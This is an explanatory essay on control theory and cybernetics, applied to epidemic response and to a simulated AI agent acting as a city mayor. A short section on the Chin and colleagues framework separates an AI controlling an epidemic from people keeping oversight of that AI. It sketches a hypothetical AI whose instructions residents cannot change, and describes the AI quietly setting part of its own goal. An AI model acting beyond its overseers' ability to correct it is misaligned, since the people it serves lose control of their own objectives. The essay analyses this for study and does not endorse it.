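# Can AI keep complex social systems under control? Controllability and the limits of steering by feedback

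## What it means to have a pandemic response under control

In engineering, control means acting on a system so that it behaves in a desired way and continues to do so when something disturbs it, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. People also talk about controlling much larger and looser systems, as when central banks try to control inflation or health ministries try to control epidemics. These systems are socio-technical, meaning that their behaviour depends on people and institutions as well as on technology, and nobody has a full account of the forces acting on them. Researchers have started to put AI agents in charge of such systems, so far in simulation, and a pandemic response is one of the test cases. Whether an AI could do this in the real world depends partly on the AI and partly on limits that apply to any controller, human or machine.

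The study of those limits began with machines. In the late 1780s James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of heavy balls that swung outward as the engine sped up and closed the steam valve. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical analysis of governors in 1868, according to the textbook chapter *Historical Introduction*, and work on telephone amplifiers and wartime anti-aircraft guns later turned the subject into a general theory. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, extended the theory to living bodies and societies in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which gave the wider field its name. *What is a Systems Approach?* (Ryan, 2008) describes how the field grew. Ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 brought mathematicians and brain researchers together with anthropologists such as Margaret Mead. In his classic 1956 textbook, the British psychiatrist Ross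 Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, by which a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. Systems theory developed from biology during the same period. Its founder, Ludwig von Bertalanffy, argued in 1950 that the physics of closed systems could not account for organisms because they are open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

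### The parts of a control loop

Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2006) describes the basic feedback loop as sensing, computation and actuation. A sensor measures the system. A controller, which may be a person, an agency or an AI, compares the measurement with the desired state and decides what to do. It then acts through a lever, which engineers call an actuator, and the sensor measures the result. Disturbances are influences that the controller did not choose. In a heated room, the sensor is a thermometer, the lever is the boiler, and an open window is a disturbance. Even this simple controller works better when it acts ahead of time. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature, because heat keeps arriving afterwards.

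A timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning also controls the room's temperature, but without feedback. Engineers call this open-loop control, since no measurement of the room affects what the boiler does. The thermostat closes the loop by using the measured temperature to switch the boiler on and off. *Historical Introduction* gives uncertainty as one main reason for preferring a closed loop. If the engineer knew the weather, the insulation and the household's habits exactly, a schedule worked out in advance would be enough. It would also have advantages over feedback, because it can act before a disturbance arrives and cannot itself make the system unstable.

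The telephone amplifiers offer the easiest way to see how much uncertainty feedback can absorb. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, realised in 1927 that he could reduce their distortion by subtracting a portion of the output from the input. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by g, and the engineer subtracts a fraction k of the output from that input. The whole arrangement then multiplies the input by g/(1 + kg). If k = 0.1 and g = 100, the overall figure is 9.1. If the amplifier drifts until g = 200, the overall figure rises only to 9.5. An engineer who is wrong about the amplifier by a factor of two is therefore wrong about the result by only 5 per cent. Feedback weakens the signal, but further amplification can restore it.

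That arithmetic is the best reason to hope that someone could steer a system without fully understanding it. But it depends on the correction pushing in the right direction and arriving promptly. Åström and Murray warn that feedback applied incorrectly can make a system oscillate or send it out of control.

Loops can also either damp a change or amplify it. In a damping loop, which engineers call negative feedback, the response opposes the change, as when the governor slows an engine that has sped up. In an amplifying loop, or positive feedback, the response adds to the change. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Many amplifying loops run without a controller, including epidemics, in which infected people infect others.

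### A city of one million, with an AI setting the rules

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) studies such a loop in a simulation. An AI agent plays the mayor of a city of one million people during an epidemic. Every seven days it receives the past week's average daily new cases, the restriction it last imposed, and a sample of earlier weeks from its memory. It forecasts the coming week and then sets a level of business restrictions, G, between 0 (everything open) and 1 (complete lockdown). The simulation runs for another seven days under that restriction, and the cycle repeats for a year. The case report is the sensor and G is the lever. One of the disturbances is a random factor that multiplies transmission by between 0.5 and 1.5 each day.

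The epidemic itself follows the SEIR model, a standard one in epidemiology, which sorts the population into four groups and tracks the flow between them:

- Susceptible people (S) can catch the disease. Their number changes at the rate dS/dt = −βSI/N, where N is the population and β the transmission rate.
- Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet pass it on: dE/dt = βSI/N − E/L, where L is the average latent period.
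- Infectious people (I) can pass it on: dI/dt = E/L − I/D, where D is the average infectious period.
- Recovered people are immune, and I/D people join them each day.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan start with a single infectious person and set the transmission rate at 0.2 per day, the latent period at 4 days and the infectious period at 10 days. These values determine how fast the controller has to work. They count a person as a case once that person becomes infectious.

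The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. While almost everyone is still susceptible, an infectious person infects 0.2 others a day for 10 days, so R = 0.2 × 10 = 2, and each round of infection is twice the size of the last. Epidemiologists write R₀ for this starting value, before immunity or restrictions have reduced it. The boundary between growth and decline is R = 1. Below 1, an outbreak adds up to a finite total. If R were 0.5, one infected arrival would lead on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 infections, counting the arrival; at 0.9 the total would be 10. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and only a shortage of susceptible people stops the spread.

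R counts infections per round and leaves open how long a round takes. For the speed, suppose that the exposed and infectious groups both grow in proportion to e^(rt), where r is the growth rate per day and t the time in days. Putting this into their equations, with S close to N, gives

(r + 1/L)E = βI and (r + 1/D)I = E/L.

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling E and I gives (1 + Lr)(1 + Dr) = βD, which for this city is (1 + 4r)(1 + 10r) = 2, or 40r² + 14r − 1 = 0. The positive solution is r ≈ 0.061 a day. Cases double every ln 2/r ≈ 11.4 days and rise by about 53 per cent between one weekly decision and the next. With no latent period, the same R of 2 would give r = 0.1 and a doubling time of just under 7 days. So two epidemics with the same reproduction number can leave a controller very different amounts of time to respond.

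A restriction level of G multiplies the transmission rate by 1 − 0.8G. To bring R down from 2 to 1, the mayor has to halve transmission, which requires G = 0.625. A complete lockdown (G = 1) brings R down to 0.4. The growth equation then gives r = −0.05, so infections halve about every 14 days. Even under this strongest measure, infections fall more slowly than they rose.

If the mayor never acts, the epidemic still ends, because R falls in proportion to the susceptible share of the population and drops below 1 once half the city has caught the disease. So many people are infectious by then that the disease keeps spreading, and in this model about 800,000 of the million residents are infected before it dies out. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan also ran a version in which residents grow cautious on their own as cases rise, which adds a second damping loop that the mayor does not control.

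### What counts as control

In control theory, a system is controllable if some choice of inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. For systems with linear equations, an algebraic test determines whether this holds. The simulated city does not meet the definition. Its state consists of the numbers of susceptible, exposed and infectious people, and the number of susceptible people can only fall, so no sequence of restrictions can take the city from 500,000 susceptible residents back to 900,000. Yet a mayor who acted early could keep infections low for months, and most people would call that control, so the definition is too strict here. It is also too weak in another respect, because it requires only that inputs exist that would bring the system to the desired state. A controller with only a weekly case count might never find those inputs, and a system that reaches the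 desired state need not stay there.

Epidemiologists use "controllability" more loosely, to mean how hard it is to stop an outbreak from growing. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, trace the usual approach to a 2004 analysis by Christophe Fraser and others, which used two quantities, R₀ and the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms. The second matters because health workers can isolate only the infected people they can find. It helps to explain why the SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 ended after about 800 deaths while the virus behind Covid-19, which spreads widely from people without symptoms, is still circulating. Thompson and colleagues add many other influences, including how fast the pathogen spreads and evolves, whether people follow the rules, and how quickly laboratories return test results, so a rich country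 may be able to control an outbreak that a poor one could not.

Their more basic point is that the answer depends on what "under control" means, which governments have defined differently. They give three example definitions, which are shown in the table below alongside the simulated city.

| Objective | "Under control" means | Where it has applied | In the simulated city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local elimination | No transmission within a defined area | Ebola outbreaks in sub-Saharan Africa; Covid-19 in Australia and New Zealand | Going from 1,000 infectious people to about one takes some 20 weeks of complete lockdown |
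| No epidemic growth | R below one | Mpox in the UK, 2022–2023 | G stays above 0.625 while nearly everyone is susceptible |
| Manageable impact | Severe cases below a set threshold | Covid-19 lockdowns to protect hospitals | G may rise and fall, provided that hospitals can cope |

Whether a policy counts as a success can depend on which standard is chosen. Suppose the mayor holds new infections steady at 300 a day for a year. If the hospitals can cope with that number, the response meets the standard of manageable impact. It fails the standard of elimination, and it narrowly misses the middle standard, which requires R below one, because a steady number of new infections means that R is exactly one. About 110,000 people, 11 per cent of the city, will have caught the disease by the end of the year. Epidemiologists call a policy that pushes R below one suppression, and one that lets the epidemic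 run at a managed level mitigation, so the mayor's policy is mitigation.

The most modest objective is not always the easiest to meet. Thompson and colleagues note that keeping severe cases below a threshold in a fast-growing outbreak requires acting well before cases reach it. If the simulated city's hospitals can cope with 1,000 new infections a day, an unrestrained epidemic at 500 a day will reach that limit in 11.4 days. The mayor then has one or at most two weekly decisions left. Objectives also change. A government may accept harsh restrictions for a few months because it expects a vaccine, and drop them when the vaccine arrives or when hope of one fades. Thompson and colleagues therefore want policymakers to state their objective before scientists calculate whether it is attainable, and to revise it as the results come in.

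*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so choosing the objective is part of control. The definition extends beyond engineering because a political party or a schoolteacher can be in control without anything like a valve to turn. It excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise, and goals achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery. Both exclusions matter for epidemics. A mayor who promises only that the epidemic will end is promising something that happens anyway, after 800,000 infections. A small outbreak can die out by chance before anyone responds, which Thompson and colleagues also distinguish from control.

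This definition's weakness is that Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A government that keeps missing its targets could lower them until it meets them, and would then count as in control. The definition can't rule this out, but anyone applying it has to name the goal and whose goal it is, which makes the change visible. The numerical definitions that Thompson and colleagues list are more useful for comparing an AI's performance with a standard, but only Chin and colleagues' definition has the parts needed to ask who is in charge.

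### Controlling the epidemic and controlling the AI

Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that pursues it. The two are easy to tell apart in a house with a thermostat, where the residents alone choose the target of 20 degrees. They are harder to separate in a delivery company, because the drivers are part of the system that delivers the parcels and also have their own goals, which the company can influence with pay and rules but cannot dictate.

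A city with an AI in the mayor's office resembles the delivery company more than the house. The residents and their elected government would be the entity, and the system would include the AI, the laboratories that report cases, the inspectors who enforce closures and the businesses that comply with the rules or evade them. In the simulation, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan stand in for the electorate. Their prompt gives the agent the role of a democratically elected mayor, stresses both public health and economic activity, and favours keeping the city open when feasible. As they describe it, the prompt states values but sets no ceiling on infections. The agent has to turn those values into a number each week, so it decides how many infections to accept in order to keep restaurants open, and the system that was supposed only to pursue the goal now sets part of it.

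So there are two feedback loops. In the first, the AI observes the epidemic and adjusts the restrictions. Whether it can control the epidemic depends on how strongly the restrictions affect the spread, how good its information is and how fast it responds. In the second, the oversight loop, people observe the AI and correct it by rewriting its instructions, overruling a decision or replacing it. The question for this loop is whether people can control the response that the AI runs.

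Chin and colleagues argue that losing control of an AI and losing control of events are different, and that either can happen without the other. Much writing on AI risk treats them as the same thing or assumes that one leads to the other. People might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI, and might lose it through disruption alone, with no AI taking over. In the simulated city, an AI might hold infections at 300 a day all year while the residents, who would by now accept 600 in exchange for open restaurants, have no way to change its instructions. Or the residents might be free to switch the AI off at any time, yet face an epidemic that no restriction they have can contain.

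## Whether the controller has enough levers and enough responses

A controller can fail to contain an epidemic because it has too few levers or too few responses. A response is one setting of the levers, so a single lever with a hundred settings offers a hundred responses. Control theory has an exact test for whether there are enough levers, and cybernetics has a counting rule for whether there are enough responses. A controller can pass either test and fail the other.

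### One lever for two cities

Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, trace the test for levers to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1963. It applies to linear systems, which engineers write as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the N variables that make up the state, the matrix A describes how they affect one another, B describes which of them the levers push on, and u gives the settings of the levers. Kalman's test counts the linearly independent columns in the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B, placed side by side. The system is controllable exactly when there are N. The columns of B are the directions in which the levers push the system directly, and the columns of AB are the directions in which the system then carries those pushes. If the columns of all the matrices together span fewer than N dimensions, no sequence of settings can take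 the system to every possible state.

Suppose that two cities, A and B, have no travel between them, and that infections in each would grow at a rate of 0.10 a day. A national quarantine programme isolates the same number of infectious people in both. At 100 isolations a day it holds each city steady at 1,000 infectious people, because growth adds 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 a day. Let x_A and x_B be the number of infectious people above this plan, and u the number of daily isolations above 100. Then

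dx_A/dt = 0.10x_A − u and dx_B/dt = 0.10x_B − u.

The lever pushes in the direction (−1, −1), and the system's dynamics turn that push into (−0.10, −0.10), which points the same way, so there is only one independent column where Kalman's test requires two. Subtracting one city's equation from the other cancels u and leaves an equation for the gap between the cities, which grows at a rate of 0.10 a day. If A starts 10 people above plan and B starts 10 below, the gap of 20 doubles every seven days whatever the programme does.

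Now suppose infections in B grow at 0.11 a day, with a planned level of 909 people so that 100 isolations still hold it steady. The system turns the push (−1, −1) into (−0.10, −0.11), which points in a different direction, so the two cities pass the test. One shared lever can now, in theory, bring both back to plan from any starting point. By Liu and Barabási's general rule, unconnected cities need as many independent levers as there are cities in the largest group with identical growth rates. Fifty cities with slightly different rates could therefore share one lever. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that the single signal would still have to reach every city.

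### Effort and ceilings

Kalman's test allows lever settings of any size. To compare how demanding different settings are, engineers calculate the control effort, usually by squaring u and adding up the result over time. Liu and Barabási note that the right measure depends on the application. For a rocket, it might be the fuel burned. In the two-city example, with growth rates of 0.10 and 0.11, the squared measure gives the following minimum efforts for returning to plan within 60 days.

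| Starting position | Levers | Minimum effort | Largest change in daily isolations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities 10 people above plan | One shared | 42 | 4 |
| A 10 above, B 10 below | One shared | 37,000 | 88 |
| A 10 above, B 10 below | One in each city | 42 | 2 |

The correction is easy with one lever in each city, but takes almost 900 times the effort with a shared lever. The shared-lever correction that takes the least effort begins by cutting isolations from 100 a day to 12. Infections rise in both cities until each has about 300 more infectious people than planned, around the ninth or tenth day. Isolations then climb to about 139 a day, and both cities return to plan. This works because infections grow slightly faster in B than in A, so B catches up while both are well above plan. Any schedule must let infections rise first, since a gap of 20 people starts to close only once B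 is more than 200 above plan. If the growth rates were 0.100 and 0.101, the cities would still pass Kalman's test, but the effort would be almost 90 times larger again.

Real levers also have limits. The programme can't isolate a negative number of people, so the correction that takes the least effort would be impossible if the cities started 12 people above and below plan instead of 10. Capacity is also limited. If the programme can isolate at most 200 people a day in each city, it loses control of A once more than 2,000 people there are infectious, because growth then adds infectious people faster than the programme can isolate them. In the simulated city that Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan studied, even a complete lockdown leaves a fifth of transmission in place, so it can push R below one only if R₀ is below 5. With a variant whose R₀ was 6, R would be 1.2 under complete lockdown, and the epidemic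 would keep growing until immunity slowed it.

The test can also be too pessimistic. Engineers often apply it to a linear approximation of a nonlinear system near one operating point. Liu and Barabási give the example of a front-wheel-drive car at rest with its wheels straight. In the approximation, the car cannot move sideways or turn, so it fails the test, but drivers can still park it by steering and driving in the right sequence. Failing the test near one operating point therefore does not prove that a nonlinear system is uncontrollable. This caveat does not apply to the two cities with identical growth rates, because their equations are already linear.

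### Steering a network from a few nodes

Cities and people influence one another, so a lever applied to one may also affect others. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes need their own input for the whole network to be controllable. They called these driver nodes. Their method requires knowing which nodes influence which, but not how strongly, so it was attractive for systems that nobody can measure in full.

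The method finds the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node is a driver if no link in this set points to it. In a chain, where each node influences the next, only the top node needs an input. In a star, where one hub influences three followers, three of the four nodes need inputs. The hub sends the same signal to all its followers, so it cannot steer them separately, just as the quarantine programme could not steer two identical cities separately.

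Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. In gene regulation networks, about 80 per cent of the nodes were drivers. Several social networks needed a much smaller share. It was 19 per cent in a network of trust among college students and 4.5 per cent among 82,168 users of the website Slashdot, and a single driver was enough for a network of 77 people in a manufacturing company. The share was much higher in other networks of trust, at 67 per cent for votes among Wikipedia editors and 55 per cent for the review site Epinions. The number of links at each node explained most of the variation, and sparse networks with very uneven numbers of links needed the most drivers. The drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes.

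Read literally, the result for the company means that an outsider could put all 77 people into any combination of states by influencing one of them. That is hard to believe, and later work gives several reasons to doubt it. One is that the number of drivers depends heavily on a modelling choice. Liu and Barabási report that if every node also affects its own future, as infections in a city do, and the nodes' own growth rates are free to differ, the method returns a single driver for any network. If the growth rates are all identical, the number of drivers is the same as if the nodes did not affect their own futures.

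Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, tested the method on networks small enough to check every state. Each node in these networks is on or off, and a rule sets its next state from its inputs. In one three-node network, the first node influences the other two and the second influences the third. This wiring allows 64 sets of rules. According to the method, an input to the first node always controls the network, but it did so for only 8 of the 64. Many of the other sets contain a node that ignores its inputs, but even among the 20 sets in which every link matters, the prediction held for only 4.

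The method erred in both directions on models of real cells. In a 12-variable model of cell division in yeast, it identified cell size as the only driver needed, but intervening on cell size made only about 2 per cent of the possible states reachable on average. In a 17-variable model of fruit-fly development, it identified four drivers as necessary, yet three were enough to move the system between any two of its stable patterns. None of the predicted sets of four could reach more than about 7 per cent of all states. Gates and Rocha argue that moving between stable patterns is usually what matters for cells, and that the formal definition of controllability requires far more than anyone needs, as it did for the simulated city.

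Even when a system is linear and its equations are fully known, a controller with too few inputs may be unable to steer it in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated random networks that pass Kalman's test with a single driver, and tried to calculate the inputs that would take them to a chosen state with the least effort. The calculation almost always failed until about a fifth of the nodes had their own inputs, and then almost always succeeded. More precise arithmetic helped little, because the sensitivity to rounding errors grows exponentially as inputs are removed. Sun and Motter also proved that a system with fewer inputs than variables generally has to take a long detour to reach some targets, even very close ones. In networks of 100 nodes with 15 drivers, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was 100,000 units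 long.

Liu and Barabási reply in part that engineers prefer feedback and rarely use inputs worked out entirely in advance, because noise makes those inputs unreliable. Feedback would correct the rounding errors but would not remove the detour, which follows from the equations themselves, as it did for the two cities. According to *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Motter, 2022), many researchers have since moved from asking whether a network is controllable to asking how hard it is to control, and from controlling whole networks to controlling chosen parts. For a pandemic response, the 2011 driver counts are best read as a warning about levers that send everyone the same signal, not as an estimate of how many people or places a government would have to influence.

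### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Kalman's test leaves out the variety of things that can go wrong, which Ashby's law of requisite variety addresses. Ashby presented regulation as a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. The controller sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response, aiming for as few different outcomes as possible, ideally a single good one. The table below has six disturbances and three responses, with letters for the outcomes.

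| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | d | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | d |
| 6 | f | d | e |

If only the first three disturbances can occur, the controller can always obtain outcome a by answering disturbance 1 with response 1, disturbance 2 with response 3 and disturbance 3 with response 2. If the other three can also occur, outcome a is not always available, and the controller can at best limit the outcomes to two, such as a and d.

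The general law follows from the fact that no letter appears twice in the same column of this table. If the controller gives the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes, so with three responses it can bring at most three disturbances to any one outcome. Twelve disturbances therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need twelve responses.

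In *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013) want to use the law to defend computer networks. In their version, the variety of outcomes cannot be less than the variety of disturbances divided by the variety of responses. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the division into a subtraction and measures variety in bits. Twelve disturbances amount to log₂12 ≈ 3.58 bits and three responses to log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so at least 2 bits of variety remain, which again means four outcomes. This is only a minimum, and more variety will remain if the table is less convenient or the controller chooses badly.

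Many real systems break the assumption that no column contains a repeat. If a city has 1,000 spare hospital beds, outbreaks that send 300, 600 or 900 people to hospital all have the same outcome under the same response, because everyone who needs a bed gets one. Engineers call such a reserve a buffer. If each response gives the same outcome for up to two disturbances, three responses can bring six disturbances to one outcome, and the minimum number of outcomes for twelve disturbances falls from four to two. If each response absorbs four disturbances, the minimum is one. Spare beds, stockpiled masks and existing immunity can all reduce the number of responses needed.

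Coarser goals have a similar effect. The goal of local elimination allows only one outcome, while the goal of manageable impact allows any outcome in which hospitals cope. If three responses leave four possible outcomes, and all four meet the looser standard, a government has enough responses, although it could not have achieved a single fixed number of infections. The number of responses a controller needs therefore depends on its objective as well as on the world.

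A controller that lacks an independent lever can't make up for it with extra responses. The quarantine programme can choose any number of isolations from 0 to 200 each day, which gives it 201 responses, or 7.7 bits, but none of them narrows the gap between two identical cities. Two programmes, one for each city, could narrow it with only a few settings each if the deviations were small. The number of responses shows the best a controller could achieve if those responses act on what needs correcting.

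### What a bit of information is worth

To use its responses well, a controller has to know which disturbance has occurred. Adams and colleagues also cite Ashby's point that a regulator cannot do better than its capacity as a channel of communication. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned a closely related idea into a theorem. They measure uncertainty about the state of a system by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂p, where p is the probability of each possible state. Two equally likely states have an entropy of 1 bit, and a state known for certain has an entropy of 0. Their theorem is

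ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback can remove, ΔH_open is the most that any controller can remove without observing the system, and I is the information that the controller with feedback gathers about the system's state. Under the theorem, each bit gathered lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, which sets out the theorem at greater length, adds that ΔH_open is the maximum over all starting conditions, so it may be more than a controller could remove without observation from its actual starting conditions.

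Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that has two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping without looking leaves them equally likely. A controller that looks first gains 1 bit of information and flips only the 1s, so the system always ends at 0. If the controller's reading is right only nine times out of ten, it carries 0.53 bits, and the system ends at 0 in 90 per cent of cases. Uncertainty about the state then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction equal to the information the controller gathered.

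If the controller had a reset button that set the state to 0 from either starting point, however, it could remove the whole bit without observing the state. Blunt measures such as a complete lockdown work partly like a reset, because they push infections down wherever they are. A controller that can impose them needs less information than one that relies on targeted measures, but they harm the public by closing businesses and schools.

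Touchette and Lloyd work out how much information a controller needs when a chaotic system amplifies errors, and the same reasoning applies to city A under the quarantine programme. Isolating more or fewer people shifts the range of possible infection numbers without narrowing it, while the range doubles every seven days. Uncertainty therefore grows by 1 bit a week, and the programme must gather at least 1 bit a week to hold it steady. A weekly report of whether the city was above or below plan would provide at most 1 bit. This minimum assumes an ideal controller and no new disturbances, but it suggests that controlling a single city's infection total does not take much data. A hundred cities with separate outbreaks would need a hundred times as much.

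The theorem applies to uncertainty about the final state, not to whether that state is good. A city where 800,000 people are certain to become infected has very little entropy. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary, but only part of what control requires.

### Whether a controller must be as complex as the system

People often take Ashby's law to mean that a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. If that were right, no government or AI could control a society, because it would be simpler than the society that contained it. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) interprets the law this way and gives the example of a robot that fits screws. A robot that handles four types of screw must tell four situations apart and act accordingly in each. If the factory adds two types, the robot must handle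 six. Gershenson credits the step from variety to complexity to the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam, who also studied how variety depends on the scale of description. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has cited Ashby's law among his reasons for doubting that people can control a highly capable AI.

A robot that drives screws needs a separate action for each type of screw. If two types fit the same screwdriver head and need the same turning force, one action serves for both. Ashby's derivation counts the disturbances that would change the outcome, not the parts of the system or the connections between them. A thermostat works despite open windows, arriving guests and changing weather because all of these reach it as a temperature that is too high or too low.

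Gershenson himself argued against the strong reading in an earlier paper with Francis Heylighen, *How can we think the complex?* They say it doesn't matter how complicated the causes of a deviation are, as long as the controller has some means of counteracting it. Their example is a central bank, which can cool an overheating economy by raising interest rates, whatever combination of social, political and technological changes caused the overheating. They add that the controller needs a broad enough range of actions and must know which action suits which circumstances.

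The central bank also shows when a simple controller is not enough. One interest rate can restrain spending, but if an oil shock raises both prices and unemployment, a higher rate helps to contain prices while making unemployment worse. The bank then has two goals and one lever, the same problem the quarantine programme had with its two cities. A mayor does not need a model of a million residents to keep a city's total infections near a target, but promising to keep infections low in every school, factory and care home adds many more goals, which will require more levers, responses and information.

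A controller can therefore be much simpler than the system it controls if the goal is coarse, the system absorbs many disturbances, and the rest show up in a few quantities that the controller can measure and change. The claim that a controller must be as complex as the system is nearly true when every disturbance needs its own response. Pandemic control involves both situations, because the number of infections in a country is one quantity, but the reasons particular outbreaks persist vary from place to place.

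### What a capable AI adds

An AI can use existing levers in more ways than a human committee can. Suppose that the city of one million has 20 districts and that each can be open, partly restricted or closed. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of district rules. A committee would probably consider a handful, such as closing everything or closing only the worst-affected districts. An AI could compare thousands in a simulation every week, which gives it a larger repertoire in Ashby's terms. Gershenson and Heylighen also require a controller to know which response to choose, and an AI may be better at this. They point out that decisions are much easier when experience is used to rank the options by how likely they are to work, and an AI can draw on records of far more outbreaks than any official has managed. It may also learn more from the same reports, for example by noticing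 that infections are spreading between two districts that share a bus line. Touchette and Lloyd's bound still applies, so an AI cannot use information that the reports do not contain.

The 20 districts help only if the mayor has the legal power to set different rules in each. If the law allows only one rule for the whole city, the AI has three responses, no matter how many combinations it can analyse. Better analysis also can't make a lockdown stronger or give a quarantine programme room for more people. An AI might help scientists design a vaccine, which would be a new lever, but the city would have it only after regulators approved it and factories and clinics delivered it. In the case of the two cities with identical growth rates, the gap would double every week, even with a perfect AI, until the government let the AI set a separate number of isolations for each city.

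## What the controller can see and how much it must understand

Even with a separate quarantine lever for each city, a government would have to find out how many people are infectious in each. In control theory, a system is observable if the controller can work out the system's state from a record of the measurements and its own actions. The test for linear systems mirrors Kalman's test for controllability. The matrix C describes what the sensors measure. Engineers stack the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAᴺ⁻¹, and the system is observable exactly when N of those rows are linearly independent.

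Suppose that the laboratories publish only the combined number of infectious people in cities A and B, and that the total is 2,000. If infections in both cities grow at 0.10 a day, the total rises by 200 a day before subtracting isolations, however the 2,000 people are divided, so the split can't be worked out from any record of totals. If the rates are 0.10 in A and 0.11 in B, the pair passes the test, because the split now affects how fast the total grows. But an even split adds 210 people aday, while 1,100 in A and 900 in B add 209. Daily counts of that size vary by about 14 through chance, so a difference of one person a day would be very hard to detect in practice.

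### Reports and infections

*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to outbreaks. Health departments can observe reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but usually not the number of infections. The paper uses a related term, identifiable, for a parameter with a single value that best fits the data. The share of reported cases that end in death is typically identifiable, but the share of infections that are reported is not, because many infected people have mild symptoms or none and never take a test.

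Suppose laboratories in the simulated city report 1,000 cases in a week. There may have been 10,000 infections with a tenth reported, or 2,000 with half reported. If reports stay at that level for 20 weeks, a fifth of the city will have caught the disease in the first case and 4 per cent in the second. Without restrictions, R would then be 1.6 or 1.92, and holding it at 1 would take a restriction level of 0.47 or 0.60 respectively. A mayor who chose 0.47 when only 4 per cent were immune would let R rise to about 1.2.

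A controller that knew exactly how restrictions affect transmission could eventually tell the two apart, because growing immunity would force it to keep easing the restrictions to hold reports steady. But warmer weather or more cautious residents could have the same effect. Brouwer and colleagues describe a deeper ambiguity, which arises when nobody knows how many people are at risk. One city might have a million people at risk and report a tenth of infections, while another has 200,000 at risk and reports half. If R₀ and the timing of the disease are the same, an unrestrained epidemic produces the same curve of reports in both cities, totaling about 80,000, even though 800,000 people catch the disease in the first and 160,000 in the second. Case reports alone can't distinguish the two cities, but a survey that tests blood samples for antibodies could.

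Under-reporting does little harm if the controller needs only the trend and the reported share stays constant, since reports then double as fast as infections do. But if the share rises from 10 to 15 per cent in a week, reports rise by half even when infections don't grow, which looks almost exactly like a week of uncontrolled spread in the simulated city. Under-reporting also matters if the controller has a fixed target. If laboratories find 30 per cent of infections, a mayor who holds reports at 300 a day is accepting 1,000 infections a day.

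Beregi and Parag, in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, simulated a similar problem with a disease resembling Covid-19. Each week their algorithm projected the epidemic forward and chose between lockdown, limited social distancing and no restrictions, aiming for 5,000 new infections a day. When only 30 per cent of infections were reported, actual infections fluctuated at a higher level than with perfect data. Chance variation in reporting also sometimes made the epidemic look contained when it was not, and the peaks were higher. The algorithm imposed roughly as much restriction overall as with perfect data, but at the wrong times.

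Reports also arrive late. People develop symptoms some days after infection, wait before seeing a doctor, and then wait for a laboratory result, so the counts for the most recent days are always too low at first. Epidemiologists correct for this by estimating what share of cases has been reported so far, which is called nowcasting. Suppose half of all cases normally reach the health department within three days of the first symptoms. If 300 people who fell ill on Monday have been reported by Thursday, that suggests a true figure of 600. But if overloaded laboratories have slowed down and only 40 per cent of cases have been reported, the true figure is 750. Brouwer and colleagues note that high case numbers often lengthen the delays, so the correction tends to be too small when the epidemic is growing fastest.

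To estimate current infections from reports when an epidemic is growing exponentially, Brouwer and colleagues multiply the day's reports by 2^(lag/doubling time), to allow for growth since those people caught the disease, and divide by the share of infections that are reported. With 1,000 reports a day, a lag of 7 days and the simulated city's doubling time of 11.4 days, this gives about 15,300 infections a day if a tenth are reported and 3,060 if half are. The uncertainty builds up in their projection for Michigan, made as if Covid-19 had just arrived with one infected person. After six weeks, the 95 per cent range was 1,500 to 15,100 for daily reported cases and 12,000 to 653,000 for daily infections.

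### The good regulator theorem

Better data would narrow those ranges, but a controller with perfect data might still not know how the system works. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant argued that a controller needs this knowledge. Their paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) set out to show that anyone designing a regulator, for air traffic around an airport for example, must build a model of the system it regulates. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

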